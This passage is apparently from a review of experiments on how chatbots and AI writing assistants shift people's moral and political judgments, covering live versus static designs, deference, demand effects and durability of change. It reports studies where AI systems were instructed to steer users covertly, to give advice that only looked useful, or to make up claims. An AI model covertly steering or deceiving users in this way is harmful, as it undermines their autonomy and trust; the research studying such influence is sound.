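After each round, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it. The ratings did not differ significantly between steered and neutral rounds. These data don't support Teng and colleagues' firm conclusion that participants were unaware of the influence.

The chatbot that discussed dogs and cats had nothing to convince participants of, so it isn't clear what they were rating when they judged how convincing the chat was. Even if the ratings had clearly matched, people might still have noticed the steering. Someone can see that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and rate it as convincing because its points seem fair. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that participants liked the chatbots equally, because with 53 people, the liking results are compatible with a true difference of up to about half a standard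 deviation.

In a newer trial, reported in The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. They chose poor options about five to eight times more often when the assistant pushed them, but still rated it "very helpful". Users can clearly think well of an assistant and still be influenced by it, though their ratings don't show whether they suspected anything.

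The researchers could have measured awareness better by asking participants at the end of the session to write down what they thought the study was about, and then asking whether the chatbot had tried to change their rating and in which direction. If participants named the correct direction no more often than they would by chance, that would be good evidence that they were unaware of the attempt.

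### Random direction and an unsteered discussion

Splitting the neutral cases helps with drift between ratings, but not with the effect of discussion itself. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the case in the steered rounds but not in the neutral ones, and the chatbot always pushed away from the participant's side of the scale. If five minutes of reflection on the manager makes people less extreme, perhaps because they think of something they had overlooked, their ratings will move in the direction the chatbot was told to push, whether or not it pushed.

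Discussion could instead make ratings more extreme, since many of Stanley's participants became more confident after weighing both sides. In that case, the experiment would understate the chatbot's influence. Only a suitable control conversation can show which effect occurs.

In that control, the same model would discuss the same case with participants without being told to shift the rating. It would still ask them to explain their reasons and offer comparisons, but would give equal attention to what made the act better and what made it worse. Researchers could check the transcripts to make sure the chatbot didn't favor one side. Keeping the neutral chat as well would let them separately measure the effect of discussing the case.

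The researchers should also choose the direction of the push at random, whatever the first rating was. For example, everyone might start at 7 and average 6.8 after neutral chat, 6.5 after unsteered discussion, 6.1 after a push toward leniency and 7.1 after a push toward strictness. Drift would then account for a drop of 0.2 points and discussion for another 0.3. Compared with unsteered discussion, steering would have lowered ratings by 0.4 or raised them by 0.6. Regression to the mean would affect all four groups equally, so it could not produce the differences between them.

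Teng and colleagues already have a small version of this experiment in their data. When a participant rated a steered case at exactly 5, the chatbot was supposed to choose at random whether to push the rating up or down, and a rating that close to the average has little room to regress. They do not report these cases separately, and there may be too few for a firm answer. But if ratings rose after an upward push and fell after a downward one, neither drift nor the moderating effect of discussion could explain the pattern.

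## Is live conversation needed to measure the influence?

Researchers who run live experiments accept a loss of control because they suspect that fixed texts and imagined advice give a misleading picture of how much chatbots influence people. The argument for live designs has four steps:

1. People usually get advice from AI by conversing with it.
2. A conversation can change someone's mind in ways that a fixed text can't. The chatbot can answer her objections and adapt to her, and she has to put her own view into words.
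3. How people imagine they would respond to AI advice differs from how they respond when they get it.
4. Scenario-based studies therefore misestimate how much AI influences moral views.

Even if the first three steps are true, the error may be small, because the extra causes in a conversation could be weak or could work against each other. For example, a woman who defends her rating of the nepotistic manager to a chatbot may hear a good answer to her objection, but defending her view may also make her more attached to it. If static studies always underestimate the influence by a third, researchers can still use them to find out which of two texts is more persuasive.

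### Where people meet AI advice

Many exchanges with chatbots may be short. Someone who asks whether to report a friend and leaves after the first answer has read a single message, although the chatbot wrote it for her question. An experiment that shows people a paragraph may be closer to her experience than one that keeps them talking for ten minutes.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the subject. People in the United Kingdom discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so only 42,357 were different people. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, yet conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers caution that people may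 not keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey. If they don't, a live experiment could overestimate the influence of everyday use.

There is good evidence that people say they distrust moral advice from AI but still change their judgments in response to it, so studies that ask people to imagine using AI are a poor way to estimate its influence. This doesn't favor live studies over static ones, because people who read a fixed text are responding to real advice. Using only screenshots, Krügel and colleagues showed that people follow ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge case and then underestimate its effect on them.

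### Comparing a conversation with a single message

The case against static studies therefore depends on how much conversation adds to a model's influence. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning some people to talk with a model and others to read a message it wrote.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared live conversation with a written message for two of their 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model or read a 200-word message it had written, and rated the position again. The table gives the effects in points on that scale, compared with people whom no one had tried to persuade.

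| Model | Message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | About 9.0 | 2.94 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | About 10.5 | 3.60 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was more persuasive than a static message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. The 41% doesn't match the other printed figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the gain is large either way. They say the result "conclusively" shows that conversation has a larger immediate effect, which is a fair description for these two models and this kind of message.

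In both cases, the static message had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation. A study using only the messages would have underestimated the effect of conversation but still found that the models could persuade people.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people in the United States and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position, or for a set or random side if the participant was neutral. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of persuasion:

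- a single message written without any information about the participant
- a single message tailored to the participant's background, such as age, religion and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly for the other side
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help participants find their own reasons for changing their minds

Control groups read or talked about board games. The two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers had expected the interview to be the most persuasive and the generic message the least. The significant effects on policy attitudes were about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

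The fairest way to test the effect of conversation here is to compare the direct conversation with the tailored message, because GPT-4 had information about the participant's background in both. It had none when it wrote the generic message. The tailored message did about as well as the direct conversation.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found little difference, in a Hebrew-language study of 200 people. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. They then discussed the questions on Telegram or read a paragraph about each, and answered again. For half the participants, the other party was a person, and for the other half, a chatbot built on GPT-4. All of them knew which.

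| Other party | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| Person | 21.2% | 23.6% |

With 50 people in each group answering five questions, the difference between the two chatbot conditions comes to two answers out of 250. Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading a paragraph was as influential as talking, but the study has some weaknesses:

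- It had no group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with persuasion.
- It counted any changed answer, even one that moved away from the chatbot's opinion. The researchers chose the chatbot's opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start.

The second weakness could hide an advantage for conversation. Initial disagreement often prompted people to change their answers, especially in live conversations and with chatbots. But some people who read the chatbot's paragraphs changed their answers even though it had agreed with them. If more of the changes after conversation were toward the chatbot's view, conversation persuaded people more, even though the totals were nearly equal.

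The statistical evidence for equal effects is also hard to interpret. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. They label these as evidence for a difference but interpret them as evidence against one. The label is probably a mistake, since the percentages are close.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) does not settle whether live conversation is needed. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant effect of conversation compared with single messages. But it measured how persuasive models are compared with people, and that gap stays the same if conversation makes both equally more persuasive. Each study also used only one format, and the conversation studies generally used newer models, so the effect of conversation is mixed up with the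 effect of the model.

### Why the results differ

The American and British results are more compatible than they look. The effects in the American study were small, so even if conversation had increased them by 41 to 52%, as in Britain, it would have added only about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain near the lower end of that range. However, they found no consistent trend in favor of conversation, and single messages sometimes did better.

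The Israeli study was less precise. Treating all 250 answers in each group as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference between the two chatbot conditions that runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of reading to nearly 8 in favour of conversation. A 41% increase on 18.4% would be 7.5 points, just inside that interval. Answers from the same person are probably related, which would make the interval wider.

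The conversations also differed in length. The British ones lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes perhaps a minute. The American treatments took from a few seconds to a few minutes, and the researchers deliberately kept conversations short. In Israel, participants had to fit all five questions into one discussion, while the reading group got a paragraph on each. The extra time on a topic may be what persuades people, and a longer text might have the same effect.

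A longer conversation can also hold more information. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to use one of eight approaches, chosen at random. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

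At that rate, GPT-4o would have to make about ten more claims in conversation than in its message to account for its 2.94-point advantage. Conversations across all conditions averaged 5.6 claims, so extra information probably explains only part of the gain, unless GPT-4o made many more claims than average. This estimate is rough because the approaches differed in more than the number of claims.

Argyle and colleagues kept the content of messages and conversations more similar. They had a model summarise each participant's treatment in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped strongly between the two formats. If conversation works mainly by adding new arguments, we would expect it to persuade little more than a message that makes the same arguments. But one-sentence summaries are a coarse check and would not show whether one format contained twice as many facts.

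The topics may also matter. Argyle and colleagues chose two issues because Americans were sharply divided on them, while Hackenburg and colleagues began with ten issues that had moderate public support. People with firm views may gain less from a chance to raise objections, because they are not looking for an answer.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice between a message and a conversation. In the British study, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive in conversation than the August 2024 version, a larger gap than the one between talking with GPT-4o and reading a message from it. Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments, so even a well-designed live study may give an outdated estimate of how much chatbots influence people.

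### What in a conversation persuades

Supporters of live designs argue that conversation adds three things. Two of them are that the model can adapt to the person and that the person states her view. The experiments provide little evidence that either makes a model much more persuasive on political questions.

To test the effect of adaptation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, including her initial rating and her explanation of it, and trained some models on such information. These methods added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added more than 1 point. Tailoring the message made no clear difference in the American study either. The Israeli chatbot imitated each participant's writing style, also without clear benefit.

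These results concern what a model knows about a participant or how it writes to her. Every chatbot in these experiments responded to what the participant said, including those that knew nothing else about her, so the results don't show that responding makes no difference.

In the British study, participants explained their initial opinion in writing before they conversed or read a message, so putting a view into words once can't explain why conversation was more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before offering any arguments. It worked significantly worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The motivational interview had American participants do even more of the talking, and it did no better.

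That leaves answering objections, which none of these experiments tested separately. Researchers could test it by having a second chatbot deliver the same arguments over the same number of turns, but acknowledge each objection and move on to its next prepared point without answering it. If the chatbot ignored what participants wrote entirely, they might resist it because it was rude.

### Influence without a conversation

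An AI writing assistant is interactive, but it suggests how to continue the user's text rather than conversing. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that people who wrote about public issues with a biased assistant moved toward its position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

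PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports on a study in which a writing assistant shifted people's attitudes more than a static list of the same arguments did. Attitudes shifted even among users who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

This is better evidence that interaction itself matters, because the extra influence doesn't seem to come from extra arguments. It also counts against the view that a conversation is essential, since the assistant didn't answer objections or discuss anything. The assistant may have influenced people by showing them one side's arguments while they were deciding what to say. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which suggests that they didn't need to adopt the assistant's words to be influenced.

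The assistant worked and motivational interviews did poorly, although both had people put their views into words. The difference may be that the assistant showed users ready-made phrases for one side as they wrote, while people in an interview had to come up with reasons themselves. Having someone write about an issue may do little unless something also pushes her toward a particular answer.

The researchers expected warnings to help because warnings had protected people from misinformation in earlier studies. They told some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. Participants generally did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, which is stronger evidence of unnoticed influence than Teng and colleagues' ratings of how likable and convincing people found the chatbot. To find out whether warnings fail because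 the text is interactive, researchers would also need to warn people who only read the list.

A study limited to chatbots would have missed this influence. Asking people to imagine using the assistant wouldn't have revealed it either, because even those who used it didn't notice the influence as it happened.

### Political attitudes and moral judgments

Most of the topics in these comparisons are political, and some are also moral. The death penalty is the clearest case, since people disagree about whether the state may kill someone as punishment. Voting rights for felons raise questions about fairness and what offenders deserve. Argyle and colleagues cite research showing that American liberals in particular see immigration as a matter of moral conviction. A grant for companies that let people work from home is harder to call a moral issue. Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political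 positions, some of them surely moral, but their main results don't separate the moral positions from the rest.

In the American study, the researchers found no significant difference between conversations and messages on either teaching or immigration, whichever side people started on. GPT-4 had more success moving people with liberal positions on teaching than people with liberal positions on immigration. Stronger moral convictions about immigration may have made people harder to persuade, but GPT-4 may also have had better arguments on teaching. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

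Even when the topic is moral, the measure is people's attitude to a public issue, not their judgment of a particular act. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either a live conversation or a fixed text and then compared their judgments of the same moral cases.

Outcome-based arguments worked much better in Lyu and colleagues' live study than in Wolff's static one, but participants in the live study also saw far more of those arguments and judged different cases, and the researchers scored their answers differently. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. The comparison would also look very different with the static footbridge experiments, where a short text had a large effect.

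The advantage of conversation could be either smaller or larger for moral judgments than for political ones. It could be smaller because facts seem to drive much political persuasion, and a vignette leaves few facts to add. For example, participants already know that pushing the man would save five people. Models in the British study were also less persuasive when told to appeal to a participant's moral values than when given the plain instruction, so models may not be good at using such values to persuade.

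The advantage of conversation over static text could be larger on moral questions, because moral objections are often about how a principle applies. Someone who says that pushing the man treats him as a tool won't learn much from a paragraph that repeats how many people he would save. A chatbot could ask her whether the man on the side track in the switch case is also being treated as a tool. Until researchers compare the two formats on moral cases, the British figure of 41 to 52% is a poor guide to how much static studies underestimate influence on moral judgment.

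### What a fixed text can isolate

In a conversation, participants partly determine what they are exposed to. Suppose people who send a chatbot more messages also change their ratings more. Longer conversations may be more persuasive, or people who are already open to the chatbot's view may enjoy talking to it and stay longer. Random assignment to the chatbot can't distinguish these explanations, because participants chose how many messages to send.

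Hackenburg and colleagues partly solved the problem by assigning the model's instructions at random. But an instruction can change several things at once. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People might have been persuaded by the additional facts or the additional falsehoods.

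To find out, the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1, to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims than when they told it only to use information, but it wasn't significantly more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccuracy was a side effect of making more claims and not the reason people changed their minds. With a fixed text, the researchers could have run a simpler test by correcting the false claims and leaving everything else unchanged. Krügel and colleagues made a similar edit when they deleted the reasons from ChatGPT's footbridge advice.

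A static study doesn't have to depend on one wording. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new message for each participant, using the same instructions each time. Researchers studying moral advice could do the same for the footbridge case instead of relying on two or six screenshots.

Researchers could also separate the effect of taking part in a conversation from the effect of its content by having some participants read other people's conversations. For example, one participant might discuss the manager's case with a chatbot that pushes for leniency. A second, who gave the manager the same initial rating, would read the transcript. A third would read a short message for leniency, and a fourth would think about the case alone. Comparing the first two would show what taking part adds. Comparing the second and third would show what the transcript's additional length and content add.

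A transcript of someone else's conversation would answer that person's objections, not the reader's, and the effect of this mismatch is part of what the experiment should measure. If people who read transcripts changed their ratings as much as people who talked with the AI, researchers could run many of their experiments with fixed texts and lose little.

### Which questions need a live design

Whether researchers need live conversation depends on what they want to know. The argument for live designs shows that imagined-use studies are a poor way to measure influence. It is weaker against static studies, because a single message still captures some of a conversation's effect, though it can miss a substantial part, at least on political questions and with some models.

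| Question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| How much does discussing a moral case with a chatbot change the verdict? | Live |
| Does a chatbot stand by its advice when the user objects? | Live |
| Does answering an objection persuade people more than ignoring it? | Live, with both kinds of reply |
| Does a written recommendation work without reasons? | Static |
| Does it matter whether readers think a person or an AI wrote the advice? | Static |
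| Would people want moral advice from AI, and what do they expect it to recommend? | Imagined use |

A static study can also be a good first step when a question can only be answered through live conversation. Researchers could test dozens of arguments about the manager as fixed texts, then have a chatbot use the most and least persuasive ones to see whether they still differ in persuasiveness when people can object. If an argument persuades readers but not people in conversation, the transcripts may show which objection undermined it.

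Measuring how much influence chatbots have in everyday life requires more than a live experiment. Researchers also need to know how often people ask about moral questions, how long they keep talking and how often the chatbot takes a side. Participants who are paid to discuss a case they didn't choose can't provide that information.

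## Deference, compliance or conviction

When a woman's rating of the nepotistic manager drops from 7 to 6 after a conversation, researchers can't tell from the two ratings whether the chatbot convinced her, she deferred to it or she only complied. To find out, they have to vary something else, such as the reasons the chatbot gives or the conditions under which she answers.

### Why moral deference seems worse

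People routinely defer to others on factual matters. Someone who hears from a physicist that matter has more than four phases can reasonably believe it without being able to check it. Landes and colleagues contrast this with believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so, which seems odd even if the friend or priest is right. They cite experiments in which ordinary people also disapproved of relying entirely on someone else's moral advice.

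Philosophers give several explanations of why moral deference seems troubling. A person who gives up meat because a priest tells her to knows what to do but not why, so she can't work out whether eating eggs is wrong too, or explain her choice to her family. Some philosophers say that a virtuous person responds to the animal's suffering itself and not to a report that it matters. Others say that a person who defers is living by values that aren't her own. It is also harder to choose a moral adviser than a scientific one. A physicist's predictions can fail in public, but people who disagree about meat will also disagree about which priest has a good record.

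Landes and colleagues think deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate, because it produces statistically likely text and has no commitment to the truth of its advice. They add that this lack of commitment doesn't matter to a user who weighs the model's reasons herself, since her new view then rests on her own judgment. People can learn from a good argument even when they have no reason to trust its source.

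The usual reply is that moral advice must be worth something, or there would be no point in consulting a friend or reading a book on ethics. A woman deciding whether to hire her nephew has good reason to distrust her own judgment, and a colleague with no stake in the decision may see it more clearly. Deference also comes in degrees. If she thinks it over, finds the arguments evenly balanced and lets her colleague's opinion decide, she has still done most of the moral thinking herself. The objection applies mainly to people who habitually adopt verdicts without thinking, and we can't tell from a single changed answer whether someone does this.

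### The same advice from a philosopher and from ChatGPT

In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the United Kingdom six everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. In another, someone must choose between a birthday party and a favourite band's concert. For each case, participants read four sentences of advice and then moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the generous one (50). GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

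People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, whether they thought the adviser was human or AI. Landes and colleagues conclude that the type of adviser didn't matter. But the experiment was too small to establish this, because its standard errors are consistent with one adviser being around 10 points more persuasive than the other.

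Participants rated the philosopher as slightly more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but they cared much more about what the advice recommended, rating the quality of generous advice at 78.9 and selfish advice at 39.2. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show whether the selfish advice, the generous advice or both changed people's answers.

### An adviser with a bad record

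In the second experiment, the researchers wanted people to form an opinion of the adviser before reading its advice on the case being tested. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop case or one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas. The researchers then asked for help testing an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o instructed to give either useful advice or advice that only looked useful. Participants typed in two problems of their own and read its replies. When one person asked the poor version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. After reading advice on one of the other dilemmas, participants read AdviceAI's advice on the laptop or the car and judged that case again.

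The researchers reused the text of that last piece of advice from the first experiment and presented it as if AdviceAI had just written it. Participants had exchanged messages with a working model, but they couldn't reply to the advice whose effect the researchers measured. The design therefore falls between a static study and a live one, as does the third experiment, which also used prewritten test advice.

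After asking their own two questions, participants rated the poor adviser's quality at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50 and the good adviser's at 38.0, so the poor adviser came across as intended. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives the average change in participants' judgments of the test case.

| AdviceAI's earlier replies | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |
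| Poor | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish |

The researchers chose the direction of the advice at random, so regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the columns. The adviser's record made no significant difference. With the adviser who had a good record, the two kinds of advice moved people 24 points apart, and a poor record is unlikely to have reduced that gap by more than about 5 points.

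The effect is probably larger than it would be for a typical everyday dilemma. The researchers used the laptop and the car because advice attributed to an AI had worked on those cases in the first experiment, where it had a statistically significant effect on only three of the six. Participants may also have thought better of the poor adviser once it gave sensible advice. Their average rating of its quality was back up to 0.6 after the test case, so some may no longer have considered it a bad adviser when they answered.

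### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In the third experiment, all 663 people used the good version of AdviceAI and received selfish advice on the test case. One group read the original advice, which gave reasons such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the case. The last group read absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

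| Reasons given | Average change |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 7 points more generous |

The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant, much as Krügel and colleagues had found when they deleted the reasons from ChatGPT's footbridge advice. Landes and colleagues infer that their participants were deferring to the model, adopting a recommendation because the model made it, as long as nothing in the text looked obviously wrong. The researchers compare this to how people use AI for computer code, checking only that the output seems good enough to try.

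### Were participants deferring?

That inference depends on good reasons adding little or nothing, which the experiment doesn't establish. Based on the paper's figures, the true advantage of good reasons is estimated to be between about −1 and 7 points. At the top of that range, reasons would have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

People in the no-reasons group also saw a reason, because the summary repeated that the uncle had offered $200 and that someone online might pay $300, which is the main argument for selling online. Someone who rereads this and decides that the money matters more than they first thought has not deferred to anyone. To distinguish such people from those who did defer, researchers would need another group that reads the same summary without a recommendation. They could also use that group to measure how much answers change when people simply judge the case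 twice.

The adviser's record raises another difficulty. People defer to a physicist because they think she knows physics. If participants had been deferring to AdviceAI in the same way, a model that recommended interpretive dance should have lost much of its influence. Landes and colleagues answer that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer when it looks competent. This explanation fits all three experiments, but partly because it is so flexible. They had planned to treat an effect of the adviser's record as a sign of deference, but their final account also attributes the absence of that effect to deference.

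A recommendation could also work as permission. Participants began well on the generous side, at about 25 points, and some may have been tempted by the extra money but thought it wrong to say so. If advised to take it, they could infer that someone finds the selfish answer respectable. Or perhaps participants move the slider toward any suggestion, whatever its source. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a coin toss had picked the option. If they moved as far as people who thought an AI had recommended it, deference would be a poor explanation, because people have no reason to defer to a coin on a moral question.

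The result for absurd reasons is clearer. Judgments in that group were about 14 points away from those in the no-reasons group, far more than chance would explain. So people read the text and did not simply follow whatever AdviceAI recommended. The researchers had not predicted that absurd advice would push people the opposite way, and they treat that part of the result cautiously. It is also weak evidence about how people respond to ordinary bad reasoning, because talk of squirrels suggests a joke or a broken machine. A more useful test would use a plausible but mistaken reason, such as that a promise between relatives doesn't count unless someone has written it down. There would be more cause for worry if people accepted that as readily as a good reason.

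Participants' self-reports don't establish whether they deferred, complied or were convinced. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't moved significantly further. In Wolff's two-stage experiments, people who found advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions, but some may have called it helpful because they had followed it.

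### When a change lasts

Lyu and colleagues take the shift that remained two weeks after the chatbot conversations as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. This interpretation has a basis in Kelman's work, since he meant his distinction to help specify when a change is temporary and superficial and when it lasts and becomes part of a person's values.

An internalized view should last, but people may also repeat an answer for other reasons. Kelman tested for compliance by checking whether people's answers depended on being observed. A participant who returns to the same survey after two weeks knows that the same researchers will see her answers, so if she complied the first time, she has the same reason to comply again.

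She may also repeat her earlier answer from memory. Or she might feel less sure of her 6 now but stick to it because she doesn't want to look as if she changes her mind with every survey.

Researchers could test both explanations by having only a random half of the participants give a rating straight after the conversation. Two weeks later, the other half would have no new answer to repeat or defend. They would remember only their original 7, which would tend to move their next rating back towards it. If their ratings had still shifted, that would be much better evidence that their view had changed.

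Another test is whether the new view survives an argument for the other side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. A moral view that disappears after one reply probably wasn't held very firmly. But a thoughtful person will sometimes give up a sincere view after hearing a better argument, so the reply would have to be fairly weak.

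### Putting limits on demand effects

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects. If one group hears arguments for leniency and the other hears arguments for strictness, participants in each group can guess which answer the researchers expect and give it. The groups would then differ even if the chatbot had persuaded no one.

To make the study's purpose harder to guess, Landes and colleagues hid the test case among other dilemmas and told participants that they were there to rate AdviceAI's replies. The absurd reasons also provide a rough check on compliance, because people who only wanted to go along with the advice would have followed those too. But a cover story can create its own expectations, since someone who believes her job is to judge an AI may want to show that she can spot a bad answer.

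Researchers can also present the follow-up as a survey from a different university. A participant who is only trying to please the first team would have no reason to do so in the second survey, so the test would come close to Kelman's unobserved condition. Because this involves deception, participants would need to accept that possibility in advance, as they did in the study by Landes and colleagues.

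Economists have developed a way to measure how far people will go to please a researcher: they tell participants what result they expect and see how much the answers change. In a hypothetical study, researchers would tell half of each group that they expect lenient ratings of the manager, and the other half that they expect strict ones.

| Conversation | Average after a hint to be lenient | Average after a hint to be strict |
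|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for leniency | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Neutral topic | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The smallest effect that fits these figures is 6.8 − 6.3 = 0.5, the difference between the stricter average for the chatbot that argued for leniency and the more lenient average for the neutral topic. The largest is 7.2 − 5.7 = 1.5. The chatbot's real effect should lie between those limits, as long as an open hint moves people at least as much as anything they guessed for themselves. If the lower limit were below zero, a wish to please could explain the whole result.

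### Two months and eighteen weeks

The longest follow-ups concern beliefs and policies, not verdicts on particular acts. The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory each participant believed, using evidence suited to that person, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

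The paper has since needed correcting. In 2026, the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the rules for excluding participants were inconsistent and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analysis, compared with the 2,190 conspiracy believers counted in the original abstract. The 20% fall and its persistence over two months both remain.

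The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracies that the chatbot had not discussed. Memory can't easily explain this, because participants who repeated an earlier answer would have given their original, higher rating. A wish to please the researchers could still explain it. The moral experiments with two-week follow-ups included no new cases, so they did not test for a similar spread.

But most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, and the psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remained. Moral questions also differ from conspiracy theories, because evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but a person can know all the facts about the manager and still be unsure how wrong he was.

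A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), comes closer to a moral question and has a longer follow-up. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Participants in the United States rated the idea from 1 to 9, then talked for about four minutes with the chatbot, which appealed to outcomes, duties, emotions or a story. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their view, to account for the effects of reflection and of answering twice. Outcome-based arguments raised support by 0.65 points and duty-based arguments by 0.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

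| Follow-up | People | Difference from control (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Right after | 632 | 0.42 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 |

The differences at seven and eighteen weeks were not statistically significant. (The test statistic for the eighteen-week difference implies a d of about 0.18, so the printed figure may be an error.) Sheen nevertheless reports lasting change, because people who had talked with the chatbot were still significantly more favourable than at the start (4.27 compared with 3.95), while the control group had hardly changed. But the relevant test is whether one group changed more than the other. With only about 85 people left in the control group, that comparison can't rule out either that the effect had disappeared or that it was as large as it had been originally.

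Sheen expected the change to last because a conversation makes people work through an argument. According to a long-standing theory of persuasion, views people reach by careful thought last longer than views they pick up from superficial cues, such as how impressive the speaker seems. If the theory is right, a shift that lasts for months is more likely to have come from reflection than from deference.

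In a second experiment, 867 people either discussed kidney markets or free trade with GPT-4o or wrote about their own view. The difference from the control group was no longer significant after one week (d = 0.13). Sheen then asked participants to write down an argument from the week before. People who remembered it accurately had not changed their views more than people who didn't (a correlation of −0.01), although those who said they remembered the exchange vividly had changed slightly more (0.12).

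The arguments may still have influenced people when they heard them, because people often keep a conclusion after forgetting how they reached it. Someone might weigh an argument for kidney markets and accept it, but be unable to explain her view a week later because she has forgotten the argument. A researcher who met her only then would find it hard to tell her from someone who had taken the chatbot's word.

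## From moral judgments to public issues and real conduct

Live studies of moral judgment have mostly measured how people rate written cases, so how much we can learn from them about conduct depends on how closely those ratings match what people do.

### Shocking one mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared answers to trolley-style cases with a choice that looked real. For ten hypothetical dilemmas, students in Belgium first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time. Each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one with a single mouse and the other with five. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The timer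 started at once. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

Another 83 students rated the ten dilemmas, read a description of the same set-up and said whether they would press the button. Of these students, 34% said they would not press it, compared with 16% who did not press it in the laboratory. Students who were more willing to accept a sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, but not significantly more likely to press it in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict actual behaviour.

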